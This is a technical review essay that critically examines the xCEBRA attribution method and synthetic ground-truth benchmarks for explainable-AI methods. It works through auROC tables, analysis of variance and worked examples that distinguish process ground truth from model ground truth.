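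C describes something less direct than its name, "causal influence", suggests. Suppose one latent factor z drives two regions equally, so that x₁ = x₂ = z, and decays at the rate μ = −z. Then J_g is the column (1, 1), its pseudo-inverse is (½, ½), and all four entries of C are −½. Each region appears to inhibit the other, although neither acts on the other. Raising region 1 alone would move the activity off the surface of possible values, so C gives the response to the nearest change that stays on the surface, which raises both regions by half as much. Wang and Qiao themselves state that with fewer latent dimensions than regions, a column of C does not represent an independent intervention on one region.

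Their guarantee also assumes the correct latent dimension. On a standard chaotic system with 20 variables and a fifth of the time points missing, the auROC for finding the true links was 98.6 percent with 20 latent dimensions, 95.7 percent with 15 and 71.3 percent with 10. On simulated brain scans with 10 regions and 10 latent dimensions, the auROC was 98.5 percent. With as many dimensions as regions, each region can vary on its own, so this test avoids the problem in the two-region example.

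Wang and Qiao's analysis of real scans from 339 people does not, because it uses 15 latent dimensions for 200 regions. The signed maps from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, which Wang and Qiao take as support for identifiability. This similarity shows that the maps are stable, but it doesn't establish identifiability, because the maps from every seed would also show the two regions in the example inhibiting each other.

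## Experiments with a known Jacobian

Theorem 2 applies to a perfectly trained encoder with unlimited data. Schneider and colleagues simulated recordings with a known zero pattern to test how well the Inverted Neuron Gradient finds zeros with finite data.

### Two groups of simulated neurons

Each synthetic dataset has two latent factors and 50 observed variables, or neurons. The first 25 neurons depend only on z₁, and the other 25 depend on both factors, so J_g has this pattern:

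| | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1–25 | nonzero | 0 |
| Neurons 26–50 | nonzero | nonzero |

Every neuron depends on z₁, so only the columns for z₂ contain zeros, and the tests score only the map for z₂.

In the main comparison, the auxiliary variable measures z₂, which has two dimensions. The other factor, z₁, is unmeasured and has two to seven dimensions, for a total of four to nine. Both factors drift in small random steps inside a box for 100,000 time points. The mixing functions are three-layer neural networks with random weights, and Schneider and colleagues report in their workshop paper that they monitored these weights to keep the mixing injective. They ran the test on ten datasets for each number of latent dimensions, and each dataset had its own mixing function.

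This experiment scales up the earlier two-sensor example. Here z₂ corresponds to the signal, z₁ to the heartbeat, and the first 25 neurons to the sensor that records only the heartbeat. An encoder can use those neurons to cancel the effect of z₁, but then its gradient falsely links them to z₂. The experiment therefore tests whether inverting the Jacobian removes this false link, as it should.

In other respects the data are easy, because they meet the main assumptions of the theorem: the factors are independent, the recordings contain no noise, and the encoder has the correct number of outputs. The random networks also connect each neuron to every dimension of the factors that feed it, so the true map has no zeros inside a nonzero block. This suits the proof, which establishes only which blocks are zero, but the test therefore cannot reveal errors in the individual entries of a block.

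### From scores to a ranking

A cut-off ε is needed to turn scores into a zero pattern. A lower ε identifies more of the true links but also adds false ones. Schneider and colleagues vary ε and plot the share of true links found against the share of unconnected neurons wrongly called connected. The area under this curve is the auROC, which equals the chance that a connected neuron scores higher than an unconnected one. If two connected neurons score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unconnected ones score 0.7 and 0.1, the connected neuron scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the auROC is 75 percent.

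The auROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every connected neuron scored 1.01 and every unconnected one 1.00, the auROC would be 100 percent, even though the unconnected neurons' scores would be far from zero.

Even with a high auROC, any single cut-off can also misclassify a fair number of neurons. If the scores of the two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best cut-off at an auROC of 98.2 percent misclassifies about 7 percent of the neurons, or three or four of the 50. At an auROC of 93.0 percent, it misclassifies about 15 percent, or seven. Schneider and colleagues recommend the average score as the cut-off but do not report accuracy at that or any other single cut-off. The average is a natural choice here because exactly half of the neurons are connected to z₂.

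### The main comparison

Schneider and colleagues compared the supervised and hybrid modes of contrastive training with ordinary supervised training, in which the network predicts the auxiliary variable directly. They trained each network with and without the Jacobian penalty and applied six attribution methods. They checked that a linear regression on the outputs predicted the auxiliary variable almost perfectly, so poor predictions should not explain differences in the maps.

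The table gives the average auROC in percent, with the penalty marked "+ P".

| Attribution method | Supervised | Supervised + P | Supervised contrastive | Supervised contrastive + P | Hybrid | Hybrid + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 83.1 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| Shapley values, shuffled | 82.0 | 89.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| Shapley values, zeros | 81.0 | 84.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
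| Integrated Gradients | 81.0 | 84.9 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| Neuron gradient | 79.2 | 93.0 | 80.6 | 86.7 | 79.2 | 88.0 |
| Inverted Neuron Gradient | 76.9 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 86.1 | 87.9 | **98.2** |

The full method reached 98.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 97.4 to 98.9). The next best method, an ordinary supervised network with the penalty and the plain gradient, is much simpler and reached 93.0 percent (91.5 to 94.5). The share of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 7.0 to 1.8 percent, a large improvement. The gap would look far larger if xCEBRA were compared only with unpenalised networks, whose plain gradients scored about 80 percent.

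Inversion helped only with hybrid training, where it raised the score from 88.0 to 98.2 percent with the penalty and from 79.2 to 87.9 percent without the penalty. It lowered the score slightly in the other four columns. This is expected from the two-sensor example, where inversion removed the false link only if the encoder also estimated the heartbeat, since only the hybrid networks here have outputs for z₁. The agreement is good evidence that the method works for the reason described in the theory.

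Contrastive training had no advantage by itself. With the penalty and the plain gradient, supervised contrastive networks scored 86.7 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for ordinary supervised ones. Part of that gap could come from the strength of the penalty, because Schneider and colleagues used λ = 0.1 throughout, and that value may not suit both losses equally well.

### The effect of the penalty

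Schneider and colleagues also ran an analysis of variance on the individual results. Its F statistic compares the differences between settings with the variation among runs of the same setting.

| Source of variation | F |
|---|---|
| Penalty | 597 |
| Penalty combined with type of training | 53 |
| Penalty combined with attribution method | 51 |
| Attribution method combined with type of training | 33 |
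| Type of training | 29 |
| Number of dimensions of z₁ | 25 |
| Penalty combined with number of dimensions of z₁ | 20 |
| Attribution method | 6 |

The penalty has by far the largest effect. It raised the average auROC in all 18 pairs of columns and rows, with a mean gain of 5.4 points, although four of the methods gained less than 1.5 points under supervised contrastive training. A researcher who already has a supervised network and wants a better attribution map should therefore try the penalty first.

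The F statistic exaggerates the penalty's lead because it divides each effect's sum of squares by its degrees of freedom. The penalty has one degree of freedom, since it is either on or off, while the combination of attribution method and training has ten. The sums of squares are closer, at about 15,700 for the penalty and 8,700 for the combination. The combination's sum mostly reflects the gain from inverting the Jacobian of a hybrid network.

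Although the theorem requires both the penalty and the inversion, their benefits were roughly additive in these data. Under hybrid training, the gain from inversion was 8.7 points without the penalty and 10.2 with it. The three-way interaction between penalty, training and attribution method was not significant in the analysis of variance (p = 0.71).

The follow-up significance tests are less direct than the paper's summary suggests. One pools the results with and without the penalty, then compares combinations of attribution method and training type. The other pools the three types of training, then compares attribution methods with and without the penalty. Neither directly compares the full method, at 98.2 percent, with its closest rival, at 93.0 percent, though their confidence intervals are far apart.

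The figures for Integrated Gradients under hybrid training are less certain. A complete design would give 2,160 results, but the degrees of freedom imply only 2,118. The wider confidence intervals for this one combination suggest that the missing runs belong to it, and they would make up about a third of its runs. If the missing runs were the ones with many latent dimensions, the averages in the table for this combination are somewhat too high.

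### When nobody has measured the factor

The comparison does not include plotting each neuron's activity against z₂, which is possible when z₂ is measured and is routine in neuroscience. The two factors are independent, so the first 25 neurons carry no information about z₂. A good test of statistical dependence would therefore separate the two groups without an encoder, apart from chance correlations between slowly drifting quantities. An encoder is more useful when factors are correlated, because a neuron that responds only to speed can then appear to respond to position, but the synthetic data do not include correlated factors.

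The second experiment reverses the roles and is more informative. The auxiliary variable now measures z₁, and the attribution map is for z₂, which the encoder has to find from time order alone. Neither supervised training nor a plot against the measured factor is possible here.

| Attribution method | Hybrid, no penalty | Hybrid with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 77.1 | 86.7 |
| Shapley values, shuffled | 74.4 | 87.5 |
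| Shapley values, zeros | 75.8 | 85.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 77.5 | 86.8 |
| Neuron gradient | 69.3 | 91.9 |
| Inverted Neuron Gradient | 84.2 | **99.2** |

xCEBRA ranked 99.2 percent of the pairs correctly, with a confidence interval of 98.4 to 99.8. This is the best evidence for the method, because it answers a question that most simpler tools cannot address. The penalty made an even larger difference than before, 15 points for the Inverted Neuron Gradient and almost 23 for the plain one.

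The number of latent dimensions limits both experiments. In their workshop paper, Schneider and colleagues stopped at nine because the encoder's R² fell too far with more dimensions for the map to be meaningful. Larger datasets allowed more dimensions, so the limit seems to come from a shortage of data and not a failure of the theory. Still, 100,000 noiseless time points is a lot of data for nine dimensions.

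### Simulated navigation

The next test used RatInABox, which simulates an animal's path through a box and the activity of its neurons. Schneider and colleagues generated 2,000 seconds of movement in 0.1-second steps, or 20,000 time points. They simulated 400 cells, with 100 each of place cells, head direction cells, speed cells and grid cells, which fire at many places that form a triangular lattice. The auxiliary variable was position, so a correct map ranks the place and grid cells above the head direction and speed cells.

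| Attribution method | Supervised | Supervised + P | Supervised contrastive | Supervised contrastive + P | Hybrid | Hybrid + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 45.8 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 86.5 | 78.3 |
| Shapley values, shuffled | 61.1 | 94.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Shapley values, zeros | 46.3 | 62.8 | 88.0 | 97.7 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 62.2 | 86.4 | 96.3 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
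| Neuron gradient | 63.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Inverted Neuron Gradient | 68.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Several simpler combinations matched the full method. A supervised network with the penalty and the plain gradient reached 100 percent, as did contrastive networks without the penalty. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that multiple combinations reach the maximum and take the result as a sign that xCEBRA still performs well under more realistic conditions. That interpretation is reasonable, but the test gives no reason to prefer xCEBRA to the simpler combinations.

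The reason is that each simulated cell responds to only one factor. Suppose neuron 1 is 2z₁ and neuron 2 is 5z₂. The Jacobian has 2 and 5 on its diagonal, its inverse has ½ and ⅕, and the zeros are in the same places in both. The same holds for larger block-diagonal matrices, so the encoder with the smallest Jacobian has the right zeros even without inversion. In the first synthetic datasets, half of the neurons responded to both factors, so the inversion mattered. Real recordings also contain cells that respond to both position and heading.

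The noise test on these data, with standard deviations up to 3.2, has the same limitation. When each cell responds to a single factor and the factors are independent, even very unequal noise would not give the speed cells any weight in the estimate of position. Good results in this test therefore do not show that xCEBRA would avoid the false links in the earlier three-neuron example.

The Inverted Neuron Gradient scored 99.9 percent even though the hybrid encoder had many more outputs than position, speed and heading require. This is better than the theory would lead us to expect. The earlier test of the number of outputs gave less favourable results for encoders with extra outputs.

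As with the first synthetic data, a direct comparison with the measured factor might have been enough. Schneider and colleagues calculated each simulated cell's spatial information, a standard measure of how much its firing reveals about position, but they do not report how well this measure ranks the cells.

### Running times

The table shows the time in seconds for the simulated navigation data on a single Nvidia A5000 graphics processor. Every case includes the penalty.

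| Step | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | Hybrid contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 307 | 614 | 996 |
| Neuron gradient | 2.9 | 7.9 | 26.9 |
| Inverted Neuron Gradient | 3.7 | 9.6 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values, zeros | 5.1 | 8.0 | 31.5 |
| Shapley values, shuffled | 7.0 | 15.6 | 39.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 19.6 | 65.8 | 199.5 |
| Feature ablation | 125.5 | 213.1 | 659.8 |

The inversion adds less than six seconds to the plain gradient. Training accounts for most of the running time and takes about three times as long for a hybrid network as for a supervised one. Attribution also takes longer, partly because the hybrid network has 14 outputs and the supervised one has two. Altogether, xCEBRA took about 17 minutes, while the supervised network with the plain gradient reached the same auROC in about five. Both times are short compared with recording from an animal, so laboratories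 are unlikely to choose between the methods based on running time.

### Recordings from grid cells

The only test on real data used recordings of 128 grid cells from rats, published by Gardner and colleagues in 2022. Schneider and colleagues trained a hybrid encoder with four outputs for the rat's position and ten for everything else. On held-out data, the position outputs predicted position with an R² of 98.2 percent. The other ten predicted it with an R² of 0.6 percent, with an uncertainty of about 21 percentage points. This suggests that the encoder kept position largely out of those ten outputs, as the theorem requires. It does not show whether they captured the unmeasured factors.

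Nobody knows the true Jacobian of a rat's brain, so Schneider and colleagues compared the attribution scores with each cell's grid score, which measures how closely its firing pattern resembles a triangular lattice. To calculate it, one makes a map of how well the firing pattern matches shifted copies of itself and then rotates this map. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. The grid score is the lowest correlation in the first group minus the highest in the second. (The paper lists 90 degrees in both groups, presumably by mistake, since the score could then never be positive.)

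The xCEBRA paper uses shuffled neurons as a control. It reports that a plot of grid score against attribution score separates the cell types, and concludes that xCEBRA can assign cells to known types. It does not give an auROC or a correlation between the two scores. The rival methods were also trained, but the paper reports no results for them on these recordings.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because the grid score measures the shape of a cell's response, not whether the cell responds to position. A place cell with a single firing field depends strongly on position but has a low grid score. A map that gave this cell a high score would be right about J_g but disagree with the grid score. A shuffled control avoids this problem, but it is an easy test, because a plot of firing against position would also distinguish real grid cells from shuffled ones. A harder test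 would use cells that seem to respond to position only because they respond to speed or heading, and would check the map against an experiment that varies these factors separately.

### Replications and uses by other groups

A brief search found no independent replication of these experiments and no use of xCEBRA's attribution maps by another group in 2025 or 2026. The evidence so far comes from one laboratory. The 2023 workshop paper and the 2025 conference paper give identical numbers for the main comparison and the test with an unmeasured factor, so the two papers report the same runs.

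Other groups use CEBRA, the parent method, to summarise brain activity in a few dimensions. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of recordings from many brain regions, trains a small network on CEBRA's outputs to predict behaviour. *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease* uses CEBRA to examine whether distractions change the activity of cortical cells while a mouse holds something in memory. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* applies CEBRA's time-based mode to human brain scans. These uses depend on the encoder's outputs, so their success or failure would be weak evidence about its derivatives.

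The software needed for replication is publicly available. xCEBRA has been part of the open-source CEBRA package since version 0.6.0, and the CEBRA documentation has a worked example with the RatInABox data. Repeating that example would mainly confirm that the code runs, since simpler methods also reach 100 percent on those data. The synthetic test with an unmeasured factor would be a better choice, particularly with correlated factors and neurons with different noise levels.

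## What a synthetic benchmark's ground truth is true of

Schneider and colleagues could score xCEBRA's maps because they had written the simulations and knew which entries of J_g were zero. Researchers often test methods for explaining neural networks in the same way, by generating data in which a known feature determines the label, training a network, and checking whether the attribution map highlights that feature. But the benchmark's designer knows how the data were generated, while the map is supposed to describe the network.

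*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the two standards. **Process ground truth** is the true dependence in the data-generating process, and **model ground truth** is the true dependence in a given trained model. xCEBRA's guarantee concerns the process, so process ground truth was the right standard for its tests. For a method that explains networks, process ground truth is a substitute for model ground truth, and it works only if the network has learned the planted rule.

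A small experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, shows how a synthetic benchmark's ground truth can differ from what a network uses. They trained a network on two images, one per class, each with an object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both correctly. It was still 100 percent accurate when shown only the edge objects, but fell to 50 percent, the level of chance, when shown only the central ones. A designer who had marked both objects as relevant would penalise a map that left out the central object, even though this network ignores it.

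Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem in *XAI-Units* with a larger set of 3,000 images of shapes on textured backgrounds. When each shape appeared equally often on every background, about 95 percent of the attribution for a convolutional network fell on the shape. When some shapes appeared more often on certain backgrounds, the share fell to about half, while average accuracy rose from 86 to 93 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use the background. The maps that counted as missing the shape were therefore probably right about the network.

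*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which networks did not necessarily use the important features of synthetic data. *The Blame Problem* (2023) shows a trained network whose nearest decision boundary depends on an input marked unimportant in the synthetic ground truth. If a map disagrees with the planted feature, the cause may be either the method or the network.

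### Planting features and training a network

One remedy is to make the planted feature necessary for high accuracy. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the original photographs carried no information about them. They then altered a region of every image in the positive class, such as by adding a watermark or changing the brightness. Without using the alteration, no network can have an expected accuracy above 50 percent, so a network that reaches 95 percent on 200 test images must be using it. More generally, if the designer keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise, no network can exceed an expected accuracy of r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, without using the planted feature.

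The relevant region has to include every place where an alteration could have appeared. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a network can classify both using only the top. A map that highlights the empty top edge of an image is then correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and tested five attribution methods on the 70 percent that exceeded 95 percent accuracy. Shapley values did best, putting an average of 69 percent of the attribution on the altered region when it covered 40 percent of the image. A uniform map would put 40 percent there. No method came consistently close to 100 percent. In a similar test on beer reviews, the only clue to the label was whether the articles were "the" or "a". The network's attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions, gave the articles 8.6 percent of the total, barely more than their 7.9 percent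 share of the words. Models that first select a few words and then classify from those alone did much better, and chose almost the best possible set.

This design can expose serious failures, such as that of the attention weights, because an accurate network has to use the altered region. The demand for 100 percent is less well justified. Comparing a patch with its surroundings makes it easier to tell whether the patch is unusually bright, so a good network may use pixels outside the region as suppressor variables, like the second sensor in the heartbeat example. Some of the missing 31 percent could therefore correctly describe the network.

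*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents software for planting features in time series. Each series is the sum of a background signal and a pattern in a limited time window, and the software records the window as the correct answer. In Baer's example, the background is noise, and the pattern is a pulse in one class and an oscillation in the other. The package supplies data and scores but no ranking of attribution methods.

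Baer warns that a network may exploit unintended differences between the classes instead of the pattern. Standardising each series separately could create such a difference in the pulse example. A pulse raises the average of its series, while complete cycles of an oscillation do not. Subtracting the average then lowers the background in the pulse class only, so points outside the window also reveal the class. Even without this artefact, a network might need only one trough to recognise the oscillation, and a map that highlights just that trough would miss most of the recorded window.

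### Ground truth from a formula

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) derives the correct attribution map from the formula that generated the labels. Each sample has 20 inputs, of which only five or six affect the label. The formula gives each of three classes a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding random noise. The correct map measures how much each input contributes to the winning class's score.

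Katakam's own method, also called AGOP-IxG, finds the directions in which the network's gradients are largest across the training data. It gives those directions more weight in each gradient, drops the weakest directions, and multiplies the result by the input's distance from its mean. The table shows its rank correlation with the correct map and, in brackets, the share of attribution that goes to irrelevant inputs. A uniform map would give irrelevant inputs 70 to 75 percent.

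| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 (7%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.53 (40%) |
| Shapley values | 0.64 (16%) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 (30%) | 0.40 (46%) | 0.43 (54%) |
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) |

AGOP-IxG has the best average in every column, but the scores do not show that it describes the networks best. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, so they had memorised some of the noise, possibly using irrelevant inputs. Katakam leaves out misclassified samples, acknowledging that attribution to irrelevant inputs may correctly reflect what the network used there. But memorisation can also change the gradients at correctly classified samples. AGOP-IxG gives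 less weight to gradient directions that matter for only a few samples, which brings its map closer to the data-generating process whether or not the network relies on those directions.

The rank correlations have another weakness, which Katakam does not discuss. The labels depend only on differences between the class scores. Suppose two classes have scores 2x₁ + x₂ and x₂. x₂ contributes equally to both scores, so it never affects the label. Yet at the input (1, 1), with means of zero, the first class wins and the formula assigns x₂ a third of the attribution. A network that ignored x₂ would predict the labels just as well, but a perfect map of that network would count as partly wrong. Adding the same function to every class score changes this "ground truth" without changing the data, so the data do not identify it. The share of attribution that goes to irrelevant inputs is a safer measure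 in this respect, because those inputs carry no information about the label.

### Building the network by hand

If the designer sets the weights of the network, there is no doubt about what it computes. The main network of Zhang and colleagues counts the pixels of each colour in an image and picks the most common colour. It uses ordinary ReLU units. For a whole number x, the expression

ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)

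is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference between two such expressions detects a single value, and detectors for the red, green and blue values together identify a colour. Later layers add up the pixels. Each pixel of the winning colour counts equally in its favour, each pixel of a rival colour counts equally against it, and background pixels do not matter.

Zhang and colleagues compared each map with these known contributions and failed a method if its F1 score, which balances missed and false pixels, was below 0.5. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour but failed with a black baseline, even though the background was nearly black. Ablating small patches gave the same result. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Whether LIME passed depended on the software used to segment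 the image.

They also gave the network random responses to colours outside the design, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. This undermined a common test that needs no ground truth, in which researchers insert pixels into a blank image in order of attribution and watch the output. The test's ranking of the methods correlated with the true ranking at 0.42 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours, but at only 0.02 when it responded to them.

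If a method fails on one such network, it does not work for networks of that type in general. Zhang and colleagues stress that success on one network does not show that the method works in general, since it may fail on others. They also admit that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

Lee and colleagues give evidence of how much that matters. They built small networks, each with a single kind of behaviour, then trained ordinary networks on the same data. In one case, a second input cancels the effect of the first. In another, the network computes the logical OR of inputs that are always 1 or −1. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions.

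| Method | Cancelling, hand-built | Cancelling, trained | OR, hand-built | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

For OR, the error of gradient times input is about 50 times larger on the hand-built network than on the trained one. Both networks give almost the same outputs on the data, so the difference must come from how they behave between the values 1 and −1, where there are no data. In the cancelling case, the hand-built network sets its hidden units to zero, which also makes the gradients zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks are less affected because they spread the cancellation over many units. The objection that hand-built networks are unrealistic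 therefore has some merit, at least for gradient-based methods.

Lee and colleagues reply that only a synthetic model can guarantee that the network computes the intended rule, that their cases model real situations such as a drug that masks a fever, and that they include trained networks for comparison. They do not claim to rank methods definitively, and the design is more convincing as a way to find faults. In one test, the DeepLIFT method had an error of 62.9 on a hand-built network that it should have explained perfectly. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step in the Captum library, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it.

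Complete knowledge of a network does not determine the correct scores. Suppose one input would add 3 to the output, but a second input cancels it. Lee and colleagues define the correct scores by resetting the second input to zero and then the first, which gives 3 for the first input and −3 for the second. Exact Shapley values average over both orders and give 1.5 and −1.5. The benchmark counts this difference as an error, although it only reflects a different convention about order.

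### Intervening on a trained network

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained network and use a form of feature ablation to measure what it relies on. The correct score for each part of the input is the change in the output when they remove that part.

The new framework builds on FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset of synthetic birds with parts such as beaks and wings. The FunnyBirds training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is a familiar input. The framework applies this idea to silhouettes, to time series that trace a bird's outline, and to tables of numbers. The network does not have to be accurate, because the ground truth describes whatever the network has learned. For instance, the time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63.

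On time series, RISE, which averages the output over many random masks, matched the ground truth best, with a similarity of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, reached only 0.007. The next table shows the results for the other two types of data. The region score measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from random locations, and guessing would score 0.5.

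| Method | Silhouettes, region score | Silhouettes, similarity | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

The gradient's near-perfect score on tables follows almost directly from the definition of the ground truth. Each input takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention lowers it by one step. For a smooth function, this changes the output by about 0.01 times the derivative. The other methods in the table compare the input with more distant values, so they measure something else. If the intervention had set the input to zero, feature ablation with a zero baseline would have scored perfectly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had good reasons to choose the small step, since it needs no baseline and never leaves the range of valid inputs.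 However, the result does not show that gradients are the best explanation for tabular data in general.

Removing one part at a time can also miss redundant features. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a network computes OR and both inputs are active, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. The ground-truth score for each input would then be 0, although removing both changes the output. Shapley values would give each half the credit. This design establishes the effect of a particular intervention on a particular network, which is more direct evidence about the network than a planted feature provides.

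### Built-in advantages and region scores

The gradient's result is one example of how a synthetic benchmark can favour methods that share its designer's choices. Zhang and colleagues helped Integrated Gradients by giving it the true background colour, which a user with real photographs would not know. The main synthetic tests of xCEBRA likewise met the key assumptions of its theorem.

One response is to test the methods on real data. Katakam removed the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the networks, and measured how fast accuracy fell. All five methods performed almost equally well, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset and third on the other. Katakam attributes this to the test measuring the average importance of inputs, whereas AGOP-IxG explains single predictions. That may be right, but it leaves AGOP-IxG's advantage shown only on synthetic data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues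 recommend synthetic benchmarks to complement tests in real applications, not replace them.

LIME's results on silhouettes show a different problem. It had the best region score but the lowest similarity, because it separated the bird from the background but misjudged which parts of the bird mattered. The similarities varied too much between images to support a firm ranking, but the contrast between LIME's two scores is clear. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about overlap scores in general, noting that a map can match the marked region perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

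In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) combine a measure of the order of pixel scores with measures that depend on the size of the scores. They planted geometric shapes on backgrounds unrelated to the class, and their networks reached about 99 percent accuracy. They assume that such accurate networks use the whole shape, but a network might recognise a square from its corners. Their combined measure agreed best with the planted shapes. On FunnyBirds, where the ground truth comes partly from changes in the network's output, it did no better than the order-based measure alone.

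In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that requires neither an ideal explanation nor a test of the model's sensitivity to important inputs. Baer accepts their criticism that synthetic ground truth may not match what the model has learned, but defends using it because synthetic data gives researchers full control over the data. That control is most useful when the question is about the process that generated the data.

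### One map against two ground truths

Take the earlier two-sensor example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and add a third sensor that also contains the signal and a fourth that contains only noise:

x₃ = s + e, x₄ = n.

The signal s and the disturbances d, e and n are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A network trained to predict s from the four recordings learns x₁ − x₂, as before. The table compares the absolute value of this network's gradient and each sensor's covariance with the output against both ground truths.

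| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | auROC, process | auROC, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the signal (process) | yes | no | yes | no | | |
| Affects the output (model) | yes | yes | no | no | | |
| Gradient, absolute value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The gradient does no better than guessing when scored against the process. It ranks sensor 1 above sensor 4 and tied with sensor 2, and it ranks sensor 3 below sensor 2 and tied with sensor 4. With ties counted as half, that gives a score of two out of four. The gradient ranks every pair correctly when it is scored against the model instead.

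Better training would not change this result, because only one continuous function of the recordings always returns s. A designer who knew only where the signal was planted would reject the gradient as uninformative.

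## What the guarantee says about a neural network's decisions

In the discussion section of the xCEBRA paper, Schneider and colleagues write that their map is "not with respect to a particular model" and describes the data-generating process instead. Theorem 2 supports this statement. The paper's abstract, however, opens with methods that explain the decisions of deep learning models and closes with the hope of a better understanding of "decision-processes within neural networks". That hope needs a further argument, because the way a network uses its inputs need not match the way those inputs were generated.

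Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its Jacobian without a theorem. One backward pass gives the exact derivative of an output with respect to every input. Another network may have the same outputs on all the data but a different gradient, which does not matter to a user who wants to explain this one. It is less certain how to interpret the gradient. For example, a small derivative for one input may not show that the input is unimportant.

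### Two thermometers and an alarm

Suppose the temperature z of a tank determines the readings of two thermometers, x₁ = x₂ = z, and an alarm network takes only x₁ as input. The true map of the process marks both thermometers, since both respond to the temperature, but the true map of the decision marks only the first. xCEBRA, trained on the readings, would ideally return the process map (1, 1). An engineer who took this map for an explanation of the alarm would wrongly expect thermometer 2 to set off the alarm if thermometer 1 got stuck.

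xCEBRA trains its own encoder on the readings and does not use the alarm network, so more data or better training would not make the map explain the alarm's decisions. If the engineer installed a different alarm that reads only x₂, the readings would stay the same, and so would the map.

The process map can still help to explain a decision in terms of the underlying factor. By the chain rule, multiplying a network's gradient by J_g gives the rate at which the output changes with the temperature:

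| | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 | Change in output per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process, J_g | 1 | 1 | |
| Network x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Network x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The network x₁ − x₂ detects a faulty thermometer by subtracting one thermometer's reading from the other's. Both readings respond to the temperature, but the two effects cancel, so the output does not change with it. Calculating how the output depends on the temperature therefore requires the relative sizes of the entries of J_g as well as its zero pattern. The proof of Theorem 2 provides these sizes, since it shows that J_f^+ equals J_g up to an invertible matrix for each block. Schneider and colleagues do not propose using J_f^+ this way, and their experiments test only how well the scores separate connected from unconnected neurons.

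The networks x₁ and x₂ have the same value in the last column, as any two networks that agree on all the data must. The column shows which factors in the world a decision follows. Finding out which inputs carry that information into the decision requires the network's own gradient or an experiment on the network.

### Classifiers that already exist

The guarantee covers an encoder trained with the contrastive loss and the Jacobian penalty. Inverting the Jacobian of an existing classifier does not extend the guarantee to that classifier. For a single output, the pseudo-inverse only rescales the gradient, so the alarm's map stays (1, 0). This map is correct for the alarm's decision but wrong for the process that generated the data.

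Schneider and colleagues compare their method with CoRTX, by Chuang and colleagues, which trains a second model to imitate how an existing model responds to perturbed inputs. CoRTX bounds the error between the two models but has no link to the process that generated the data. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the two approaches might become similar if the model to explain is the inverse of the mixing function. But the alarm network is already such an inverse, since it returns the temperature, and its attribution map still differs from J_g.

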